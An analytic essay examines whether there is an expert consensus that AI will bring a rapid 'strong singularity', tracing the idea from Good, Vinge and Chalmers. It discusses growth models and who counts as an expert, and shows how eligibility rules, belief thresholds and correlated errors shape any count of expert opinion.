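# Is there an expert consensus that AI will bring a strong singularity, and who counts as an expert?

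## What a strong singularity is, and what a claim of consensus says

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself so fast that technology and the economy break from their historical trends. Writers have discussed versions of it since the late 1950s. In the strongest version, once AI systems do the work of AI research, technology as a whole advances ten times faster within a few years, and the world economy grows far faster than it ever has. Some of the people who expect this also believe that experts in general expect it. Whether experts do expect it can be checked, but only after defining what an expert would have to think to count as agreeing.

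### Good, Vinge and Chalmers

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he described how this could happen. People would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then scale it up, at much greater expense, to that of a baby. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than any science had before. Good guessed that the date would be 1978.

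Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the version that later writers quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. "Intelligence explosion" now usually means a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, each step faster than the last.

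In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used "singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and people have to discard their models of the future. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge knew that the mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of an approaching singularity in human history, but thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress getting ever faster. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches. He gave no figure for economic growth.

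The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into premises that an opponent can deny one at a time. Write AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Then:

1. There will be AI, before long.
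2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

The intelligence explosion happens in the step from AI+ to AI++. This step depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He names diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point, whereas steady gains of 10% would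 increase it more than a hundredfold in 49 generations.

Chalmers thinks there is at least a prima facie case for the explosion, but he uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A reader can therefore accept his whole argument and still reject the idea of a tenfold speed-up within five years.

### Four claims that people run together

The case for a strong singularity normally passes through four claims:

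- AI will match people at every task. The survey term is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- AI will then speed up AI research, and the speed-up will feed on itself.
- Technology as a whole will advance ten times faster within a few years.
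- The economy will grow explosively.

Explosive growth has the most precise definition. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, defines it as growth of 30% a year in gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, compared with roughly 3% a year since 1900. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% and in about 2.6 years at 30%. Over a decade, 3% growth raises output by about a third, while 30% growth multiplies it by nearly fourteen. Davidson illustrates the difference with the mobile phone, which first went on sale commercially in 1983. By 2021, about 3.5 billion people used smartphones. At ten times the speed, that change would have taken about four years.

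Someone who expects HLMI need not expect an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions without enough support. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that an intelligence explosion would follow. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, from 1971 to 2014, but only by hugely increasing labour and capital, because research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold.

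The disagreement has a compact mathematical form, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out. Let A be the capability of AI systems, and let it grow at the rate

dA/dt = k·Aʳ

If r equals 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is above 1, each takes less time, and the curve rises to infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In a model suggested by economists' growth theory, with AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of computers, r equals 1 + λ − β. λ measures how much additional researchers add (less than proportionately, if they duplicate each other's work), and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth therefore leads to a singularity only if λ is larger than β. Both sides can agree that AI will help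 with AI research and still disagree about whether λ is larger than β.

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to go to infinity. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. So a strong singularity doesn't have to be a mathematical one, and a tenfold speed-up that later levelled off would count.

An intelligence explosion might also stay mostly inside computing. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, meaning that an ability such as programming could amplify itself without improving the ability to solve scientific or social problems. An associate editor of the book that contained Good's 1962 essay raised a related worry in a note, which said that some scientific problems might delay even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

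In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debate the practical side of this. Clancy points out that some research has to wait for diseases to progress or for engineers to build rockets and blow them up. Besiroglu replies that a thousandfold increase in research effort would avoid much of this waiting, because laboratories could run tens or hundreds of tests at once, design them better, and replace some with simulations. Clancy finds such answers speculative, and I agree, but nobody has shown that today's delays are fixed either. I don't see how anyone could settle this from first principles.

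Even very fast technological progress might not produce explosive growth. Clancy doesn't doubt that AI will meet few obstacles in some sectors, and thinks those may well see explosive progress. But if people don't want dramatically more of what these sectors sell, their products become cheap and make up little of GDP, and the slow sectors determine overall growth. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects no boom for a different reason. His mainline view is that growth stays at 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists that forecast alongside one by the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Both men take an intelligence explosion seriously, but their answers to a survey question about GDP would be at opposite ends of the range.

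Rapid growth can also happen without an intelligence explosion. In Davidson's route to 30% a year, AI systems only need to be as good as people at producing ideas, as long as their number keeps growing. New ideas make it possible to build more AI systems, which produce more ideas.

### A working definition

"Strong singularity" has no agreed definition, and even "singularity" is used in several senses. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense (ever faster change with unpredictable consequences), a very strict sense (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and a core sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion. Thorstad also requires growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and control humanity's future.

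As a working definition, a strong singularity means that AI doing AI research makes technological progress at least ten times faster within about five years, with world economic growth far above anything on record. The comparison is with world growth because several East Asian economies have had double-digit growth while catching up with richer countries. The tenfold figure and the five years are close to the wording of a question that Grace and colleagues put to AI researchers, which makes the definition easier to compare with their answers.

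Defined this way, the claim combines four claims that must all be true, and such combinations are less likely than they seem. Someone who thinks HLMI is 70% likely, and gives each of the three later claims a 70% chance if the previous one comes true, should give all four together only a 24% chance, even though each step seems probable to them.

### What it would take for experts to agree

An expert consensus, in the sense worth arguing about, is agreement within a field. It exists if a large majority of a group holds the view, and if whoever chose the group did so without looking at the members' answers. "The supporters of the strong singularity agree that it is coming" describes only agreement within a camp, and is true by definition, however few supporters there are.

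Any count of this kind needs an eligibility rule for whose opinions to include. The rule might require publication at a leading AI conference, or a post in an economics department. It might be based on track record instead of subject knowledge, which would admit superforecasters, people with a measured history of unusually accurate forecasts, usually on politics and economics. Even with a good rule, the count can be wrong because of non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't.

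The count also needs a threshold for how probable a person must think a strong singularity is to count as a supporter. Thinking it possible is a very low threshold, which Thorstad meets, since he doesn't hold that his reasons for scepticism make the singularity physically impossible. Giving it a serious probability is a higher threshold, and expecting it, meaning thinking it more likely than not, is higher still. Davidson puts at least 10% on AI driving explosive growth this century, and at least 25% on growth slowing so much that the world economy doubles only every 50 years or so by 2100. He should be counted among people who take explosive growth seriously but, on these numbers, not among those who expect it.

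In one small example, support for a singularity ranges from 0% to 75% depending on who counts as an expert and what counts as support. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers sorted 26 commentaries on his original article. About four called a singularity likely, another eleven or so leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and seven were sceptical outright. Support is 15% if a supporter has to call the singularity likely, and 58% if sympathy is enough. Among the eight commentators Chalmers lists as AI researchers, three call it likely (38%) and six are at least sympathetic (75%). None of the nine academic philosophers calls it likely. These percentages don't measure what experts think now, because essays for a journal symposium are not a sample of any profession, and Chalmers's definition of "singularity" allows slower change and specifies no growth rate.

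Many published probabilities are conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens first, and they can mislead readers who take them as overall probabilities. Clancy gives explosive growth a 10% to 20% chance and Besiroglu gives it 65%, but both assume AI that can do most or all of the tasks people now do. Besiroglu separately thought such AI was about 80% likely to arrive during the century. Multiplying the two lowers his 65% to about 52%, which makes explosive growth barely more likely than not, and that figure doesn't require the growth to come within five years.

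## Who counts as an expert, and who counts as a supporter

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the AI researchers' association AAAI, commissioned a panel to study the long-term effects of AI on society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. After several months of email and phone calls, they met at Asilomar in late February 2009. That August the co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and that there was "overall skepticism" about both this idea and a "coming singularity". The group suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes".

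The economist Robin Hanson cited this report against Yudkowsky, who expected an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky didn't accept it as evidence, and their public online argument about why raises most of the difficulties in deciding whose opinion counts.

### The argument over the panel

Hanson began by asking why most academic experts in the relevant fields, which he took to be AI and long-term economic growth, rejected Yudkowsky's main claims after considering his main arguments. His evidence was informal conversations with people he didn't want to name. He admitted that some understood the details better than others, but added that Yudkowsky could make the number who understood "enough" as small as he liked by raising the bar. Yudkowsky replied that he did set the bar high, and that apart from Hanson he knew of no academic who disagreed with him and had even tried to consider the arguments.

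Hanson then pointed to the AAAI panel. He found it hard to imagine that people who had reviewed the literature had never considered whether more intelligent systems would improve faster. Yudkowsky answered that the panel's report listed no arguments. He respected Horvitz, but saw no sign that anyone had broken the problem into parts and examined each one. For all he could tell, the members had exchanged a few snap judgements and moved on.

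Yudkowsky had good reasons to treat the report as weak evidence. It is only a few pages long and includes neither grounds for the scepticism nor the number of the 25 panel members who shared it. Some members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better, and it is odd to be confident that something is unlikely before defining it. Yudkowsky said he would be impressed by a critic who drew a different feedback loop from his and showed that it fitted the historical evidence equally well, whether or not the critic had read any of his work. He cited Chalmers as an outsider who had analysed the question piece by piece and would have earned a serious reply if he had reached different conclusions. Another participant in the discussion asked whether panel members who found the idea plausible would have told their colleagues, and whether the report would have mentioned them if they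 had.

Hanson's best argument is about people who can't judge the matter for themselves. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argued that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones, and that honest contrarians should admit this. If they want outsiders to give their view more credence than contrarian views usually deserve, they should point to strong outside indicators that they are right. One commenter on the blog phrased a common excuse as "Few who study us disagree", but that isn't a strong indicator, because any small group with an unusual belief, such as believers in cold fusion, could say it.

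Hanson also thought Yudkowsky had made his own test needlessly hard to pass. Yudkowsky hadn't written up his key arguments compactly for a standard journal or asked the panel members for their reasons. To Hanson, this looked like a contest over status in which neither side would approach the other first. Yudkowsky said that if Horvitz had asked, he would have sent him a book chapter immediately and taken the time to organise his blog posts, but he didn't expect senior AI researchers to take any notice of him.

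Hanson and Yudkowsky were each right about the weakness of the other's evidence. The panel was sceptical, but the report doesn't show how much thought went into its scepticism. To its credit, Yudkowsky's requirement didn't specify what conclusion a person had to reach, but he was the only judge of who met it, and by his own account almost nobody on the other side did. Neither side had a proper count. Hanson reported that a majority disagreed with Yudkowsky, while an ally of Yudkowsky's thought a majority agreed once the claims were stated precisely. Hanson said he would welcome a more formal sample.

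In a related discussion, Hanson cited the panel again and added that most economists he had talked to were much more sceptical than he was. One participant wanted to go further with exclusions, leaving out AI researchers because they had a stake and checking that any economist or philosopher who offered a probability had learned the basics of AI. Someone replied that this would exclude practically everyone except amateurs like the person proposing it. Both exclusions have a sensible motive, since people who build AI do have a stake and an economist who has never looked at AI may not know what it can do. But people who know a great deal about advanced AI without working on it or in a neighbouring field have usually chosen to learn about it, and people who find the idea silly rarely choose to.

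Another participant suggested a compromise. Requiring too much knowledge makes the group of experts small and its members similar to each other, but it is reasonable to exclude someone who claims that AI will never do something existing programs already do. This rule has the advantage that anyone can check whether a person meets it.

### What makes someone an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can rationally choose between rival experts. He defines an expert as someone who has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people, or many fewer false ones, and who can use that knowledge to answer new questions correctly. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert only needs to know the existing evidence and what prominent people in the field think of it. A count of expert opinion on a strong singularity can use only the weaker sense,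 because the stronger one excludes anyone who is largely wrong about the main questions, and nobody yet knows who is wrong.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans (2002) discuss a similar trap, the "expert's regress", in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. If the experts are the people whose claims eventually win, observers can identify them only in hindsight. But governments have to decide whom to listen to before scientists reach a consensus. Collins and Evans therefore want to judge people by their experience of a subject, not by whether their conclusions are true.

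They distinguish two kinds of expertise. According to American Scientist's 2008 review of their later book, contributory expertise means having enough skill and tacit knowledge to participate fully in an activity, such as running experiments in a specialised science. Interactional expertise, such as that of an art critic who doesn't paint, is the ability to understand and discuss a field well without being able to do its work.

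In narrow sciences, Collins and Evans leave the verdict on a dispute to the "core-set", the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on it, often only about a dozen people. They give scientists from other specialisms no more authority on it than the general public. In a field such as the detection of gravitational waves, it is clear who belongs to the core-set, because taking part requires a lot of equipment or special theoretical knowledge. Forecasting a strong singularity requires neither, so membership of its core-set is much easier to dispute.

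In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky considered what expertise was relevant to his claims about AI. He put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50%. By transformative he meant powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, which is vaguer than a strong singularity. Karnofsky was co-head of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had commissioned several long reports on the future of AI. The reports covered the cost of training AI systems, comparisons between AI models and brains, the history of hype about AI, and the prospects for explosive growth. These questions belong to AI, neuroscience, history and economics, and some others belong to philosophy and the study of animal behaviour. Karnofsky concluded that no "field" of experts was devoted to the topics of his claims, and that no obvious job or credential makes someone an expert on them.

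He also doubted that the subject suited an academic discipline. Forecasting transformative AI seemed to him closer to building a model that predicts who will win an election than to political science, which studies how governments and voters interact. He had some sympathy for a sceptic who wanted to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts had examined the claims and reached a consensus, as climate scientists have. He didn't want to wait himself, because the consensus might come too late to be useful. But he agreed that there was no robust expert consensus behind his view, and that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular.

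Karnofsky's colleagues partly avoided the problem by dividing it up. Economists reviewed the report on explosive growth, and machine learning researchers reviewed the one on training costs. Someone counting expert opinion could likewise ask AI researchers how far AI will speed up AI research, and economists how much growth would follow. Each group would answer a question in its own field, but someone would still have to combine the answers.

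### What each eligibility rule selects for

The easiest rule to apply is to count people as experts if they have published at a leading AI conference. Reviewers usually accept papers for reasons unrelated to the singularity, so whoever does the counting can't easily pick experts for their views on it. The rule finds people with contributory expertise in AI research, which is relevant to whether AI will match people and speed up its own development. That expertise is much less relevant to whether world output will grow by 30% a year. Karnofsky compared relying only on AI researchers to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. People who build a technology have some of the relevant knowledge, but forecasting its effects is a different activity.

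Even this rule can be slightly circular. Goldman points out that credentials depend on agreement, because established authorities certify people who know what those authorities consider the field's basic facts. If the authorities consider an idea disreputable, they may therefore train new members of the field to dismiss it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote in 2007 that the vast majority of AI researchers were deeply sceptical of the optimism of Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity. Their scepticism might reflect knowledge of AI, professional habit, or both.

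Having published on the singularity is a more relevant qualification, but it favours people who think the subject deserves a paper. Fisher and Severini say the academic disciplines best placed to study long-term technological change have often treated it dismissively. Some sceptics, such as Thorstad, do publish on the singularity, so the rule doesn't guarantee agreement. It works worst for people who think nobody can usefully forecast technology so far ahead, because they have an opinion on the question but little reason to publish a forecast.

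Yudkowsky's rule that a person must have studied the arguments helps exclude uninformed opinions, which aren't worth much. The rule becomes circular when a supporter decides who has studied enough and treats disagreement as a sign of not having understood. Measuring how much someone has read wouldn't solve this. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on Collins and Evans's book, distinguishes knowledge gained from reading a field's literature from interactional expertise, since a reader may not learn what people in the field consider important. In a fairer test, sceptics would explain the case for a strong singularity well enough to satisfy its supporters, and supporters would explain the case against it well enough to satisfy sceptics. Judges who didn't know which side each person was on could mark the answers.

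People who work at leading AI laboratories get early experience of new systems, often including ones the public hasn't seen, but they also have a stake in the answer. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. An interest can distort sincere opinions, so the researchers needn't have lied. Laboratories that aim to build very powerful AI also tend to attract people who think this is possible, so counting their employees as experts partly selects for the belief being measured. Interests can also work in the other direction. In the 2009 discussion, one participant suggested that academic AI researchers might lose funding if they agreed with popular fears of an intelligence explosion.

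Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. He gives the example of a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in 2130, which ordinary people can't check now but anyone there will be able to check on the day. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right probably knows something that others don't. A forecasting record is also hard to fake, and it doesn't depend on what a person thinks about AI. But nobody has a record of predicting singularities, and superforecasters' successes usually come from questions with much shorter horizons.

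Both sides have made poor predictions. Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, argues that growth under competition eventually levels off in an S-shaped curve. According to Fisher and Severini, he fitted such a curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72%, whereas in the United States it is now about 92%. Modis said that his figure was only notional. Neither mistake is much evidence of which side is right today, and someone could make either camp look bad by choosing which past predictions to score.

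Peer nomination selects for reputation, and its results depend heavily on whom the organiser asks first. Scientists often judge a colleague partly by whether the colleague agrees with them, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. In indirect calibration, they rely on the judgement of people they have already rated this way. If the first nominators believe in a strong singularity, they are likely to nominate others who do, and sceptics will likewise nominate sceptics. Goldman's analysis suggests remedying this by starting with people who have verified track records and letting them nominate others.

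### How the group changes the answer

Suppose that 1,000 people have some claim to be experts, and that each either supports the strong singularity or doesn't. The numbers are invented.

| Group | People | Supporters | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have not studied the question | 800 | 160 | 20% |
| Have studied it, but don't work on it full time | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| Work on it full time | 50 | 45 | 90% |
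| Everyone | 1,000 | 280 | 28% |

Support is 28% among everyone, 60% (120 of 200) among those who have studied the question, including the full-timers, and 90% among the full-timers alone. From the same answers, one newspaper could report that most experts reject the strong singularity, another that most informed experts accept it, and a third that the specialists are nearly unanimous.

The full-timers hardly affect the overall figure. If all 45 supporters among them changed their minds, overall support would fall only from 28% to 23.5%. People who trust specialists will find it absurd that the best-informed have almost no influence, while those who suspect that mainly believers take such jobs will be glad. The table can't show which view is right, because support would rise with study whether studying the question persuaded people or people who were already persuaded chose to study it. To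 find out, a researcher would have to ask the same people before and after they studied it.

Collins and Evans describe a different pattern in established sciences. Scientists in the core-set constantly hear counter-arguments from their rivals and are slow to become certain. The most certain are usually scientists just outside it, who know the work from summaries that leave out the doubts. Collins and Evans sum this up as "distance lends enchantment". If the people closest to a question are the most certain, as in the table, the evidence may be unusually strong, or their rivals may have left or never joined. It therefore helps to check whether the inner group still includes people who argue back.

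### How the threshold changes the answer

The table treats support as yes-or-no, but people hold beliefs with different degrees of confidence. Suppose five experts put the probability of a strong singularity at 5%, 20%, 50%, 60% and 90%. If a supporter is anyone who gives it at least 10%, four of the five qualify, and support is 80%. If a supporter has to think it more likely than not, only the last two qualify, and support is 40%. If a supporter has to think it at least as likely as not, the expert at 50% also qualifies, and support is 60%. The average probability is 45%.

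A 10% threshold is defensible, because a 10% chance of such a large change would justify a lot of preparation. A government may well want to know how many experts think the chance is that high. But it is a mistake to report that everyone who meets the threshold expects a strong singularity. Of the four people who meet it, one thinks it probably won't happen and another thinks the odds are even.

Three possible groups and three possible thresholds give nine percentages from one survey, and an organiser who has seen all nine can usually find one to suit either side.

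### Three people who are hard to classify

Hanson, whom Yudkowsky treated as his main academic critic, is only partly a sceptic. He expects a new era of very fast growth, but he doubts "foom", the idea that a single AI system will suddenly improve itself far beyond everyone else. In Hanson and Hanania (2023), *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, he argues from world history that foom has a very low starting probability. Firms, he says, are already superintelligences of a kind, and they improve only slowly. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all.

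The working definition of a strong singularity doesn't require a single dominant system, so Hanson's rejection of foom doesn't count against him, and his views on growth put him on the supporters' side. But the definition also requires AI to speed up technology by doing AI research, and very fast growth could happen without that. Anyone counting carefully would ask him about this separately before putting him on either side. Hanson also told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that with most problems one should wait until they appear in a substantial form before trying to deal with them. This advice could be mistaken for doubt about a singularity, but someone can give it and still expect enormous change.

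Whether Ege Erdil counts as a supporter depends on the probability threshold and the date chosen. Erdil is a researcher who used to run Epoch AI with Besiroglu and then started a company to automate work. In a debate with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Both men count as supporters if the threshold is 10%, but only Kokotajlo does if it is "more likely than not". They agreed that the difference wasn't huge, because either probability is high enough to demand a serious plan.

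Erdil's 20% is for an event before 2029, but the working definition sets only how fast the change must be, not when it must begin. His median date for full automation is 2040, so he may well give a higher probability to a later explosion. His timelines seem to have shortened. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he previously thought it would take 30 to 35 years or more for AI to drive substantial economic growth, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expected 10 to 15. In the podcast itself, Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, Erdil agreed that his timeline was about three times as long as Barnett's. Full automation and substantial growth are different events, so these figures don't show exactly how far he moved.

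Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the debate, has changed his view more openly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he described himself as moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish in the long term". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, on 24 November 2026, he said that he expected superintelligence by 2030, and that he had spent the previous year and a half arguing that models were less useful because they couldn't learn as people do. On a question about the next five years, he would probably have counted as a sceptic in 2025 and would now count as a believer in superintelligence, but on a question with no date he might have been on the same side both times. Predicting superintelligence by 2030 also isn't quite the same as predicting a strong singularity, which depends on how fast technology or the economy would then grow.

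It is also uncertain whether Patel counts as an expert. He is a professional interviewer and isn't known for publishing AI research, but he has questioned many AI researchers at length about their work, which is a good way to acquire interactional expertise. He would count if experts only had to have studied the arguments, but probably not if they had to have published at AI conferences.

### Transformationalists and sceptics

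Fisher and Severini divide people into "transformationalists", who think that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and sceptics, who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable. Fisher and Severini put Vinge in this group, along with Kurzweil, who expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider the change likely but not guaranteed. Weak sceptics, such as Modis, also make long-range predictions, but disagree about the rate of growth or the right model. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, a member of the 2008–09 AAAI panel, think that long-range predictions of technology are meaningless or should have low priority.

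Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and people could recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will keep ahead of the bottlenecks that slow it down. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, stays steady if they grow equally fast, and leads to a singularity if innovations grow faster. Fisher and Severini think that none of the three questions has a scientifically provable answer, so they want the debate to include far more political theorists, epistemologists and philosophers of history, science and technology.

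The scheme is useful because it separates people who are certain from people who only think something likely, which headlines about what experts believe usually don't do. It also shows why knowing how current AI systems work isn't enough to settle the dispute, which supports Karnofsky's point about the missing field. But data on research productivity, for example, do provide some evidence about innovation and bottlenecks, so Fisher and Severini go too far if they mean that evidence can't favour one answer over another.

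The scheme doesn't provide a belief threshold. "Strong" transformationalists are certain, while "strong" sceptics are unwilling to make long-range predictions, so the four groups don't form a scale from most to least confident. Erdil, who gives a 20% chance before 2029, has no obvious place in the scheme. Patel was arguably a weak transformationalist both before and after he changed his mind, because the scheme doesn't take dates into account. AI could also profoundly change society without making technology advance ten times faster, so many transformationalists may not expect a strong singularity.

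Their proposal to widen the range of experts could also change the result of any count. Among the commentators on Chalmers's article, the AI researchers were more willing than the philosophers to call a singularity likely.

### Tests for a fair rule

Anyone counting expert opinion can guard against most of these problems by deciding in advance who is eligible, how the claim is worded, the date by which it must come true and the belief threshold for counting as a supporter. In the invented example, publishing the choice of group beforehand would prevent the organiser from looking at 28%, 60% and 90% and reporting whichever figure he prefers.

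Someone should also be able to apply the rule to a list of names and qualifications without knowing what those people think about a strong singularity. AI publications pass this test, and so do forecasting records if the organiser chooses which questions to score before seeing who did well. "Has understood the argument" passes only if independent judges decide who has understood it. Passing isn't enough, because a rule that ignores people's opinions can still favour people who hold a particular view, as the rule about working at a leading laboratory probably does.

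The rule for who counts as an expert should apply equally to both sides. If economists must study AI before their doubts count, AI researchers should have to study the economics of growth before their predictions of explosive growth count. If a financial interest disqualifies people who build AI, it should also disqualify people who raise money by warning about AI. One participant in the 2009 discussion accused Yudkowsky's own institute of raising money this way.

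Belief thresholds should also be applied equally to both sides. In the example, four of the five experts give a strong singularity at least a 10% chance, which could be reported as "four in five experts take a strong singularity seriously." But all five give at least a 10% chance to its not happening, so by the same standard they all take that possibility seriously. If the threshold is instead more than 50% for both sides, two experts expect a strong singularity, two expect that there won't be one, and one is undecided.

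More than one rule can pass these tests. A count of AI researchers and a count of superforecasters can both be fair and still produce different results, because the two groups know different things. An organiser should then report both figures and the threshold used for each. If only one group has a large majority, it is accurate to report a consensus of AI researchers, or of superforecasters, but calling it a consensus of "experts" would overstate the agreement.

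## When agreement among experts is evidence

Suppose an organiser applied a fair rule and found that nine in ten members of some group expected a strong singularity. Their agreement could give outsiders strong evidence that one is coming, or almost none, depending on how the members came to agree.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that under these assumptions larger groups have more reliable majorities, and the chance of a correct majority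 approaches 100% as the group grows.

If three judges decide independently and each is right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With eleven such judges the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

But if each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. When each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of eleven judges is right about 25% of the time, and a vote of 101 only about 2%. A vote is therefore evidence for its result only if the voters do better than chance on that kind of question. Weather forecasters have track records showing that they do, but nobody has such a record on singularities.

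An outsider should also ask why experts nearly all agree. Eleven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would all give the correct answer only about once in 275 cases. If a group agrees almost completely on a question that looks hard, either the question is easier than it looks or the members' opinions aren't independent.

### Shared evidence

People can make the same mistakes without influencing each other. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and if a convincing witness lied, most of them will vote the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later version of the theorem, by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, that allows for such common causes. Larger groups are still more reliable in this version, but even an unlimited number of voters can be wrong.

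For example, suppose the evidence that all experts share is misleading one time in six. Each expert has a 65% chance of being right when the evidence is good and a 35% chance when it is misleading. Overall, each expert is right 60% of the time, as in Condorcet's example. But the majority of a huge group will almost always be right when the evidence is good and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it will be right only about 83% of the time. Adding more experts can't help, because they would all read the same evidence.

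For numerical forecasts, there is a formula for how much information the group loses. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose that n experts make estimates whose errors all have variance σ², and that any two experts' errors have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent experts it would be σ²/m. Setting these equal gives

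m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | 10 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth | 1,000 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, 100 experts are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and adding 900 more raises that number by less than 0.1. With a correlation of r, the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, however many experts are added. Adding a few people who think differently is therefore usually more useful than adding many who think like the rest.

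Real correlations can be much higher than 0.3. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite an average of 0.60 among thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages it would sell. Other studies they cite found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But these are correlations between judgements, and the formula uses correlations between errors. Two excellent forecasters will agree closely because both are nearly right, so their agreement doesn't show that their errors are correlated.

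Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. He took 40 panels, in which 698 experts had given probability ranges for 586 quantities, and measured where the true value fell within each expert's range. The average correlation between experts was 0.39. With that correlation in the formula, even an unlimited number of experts is equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

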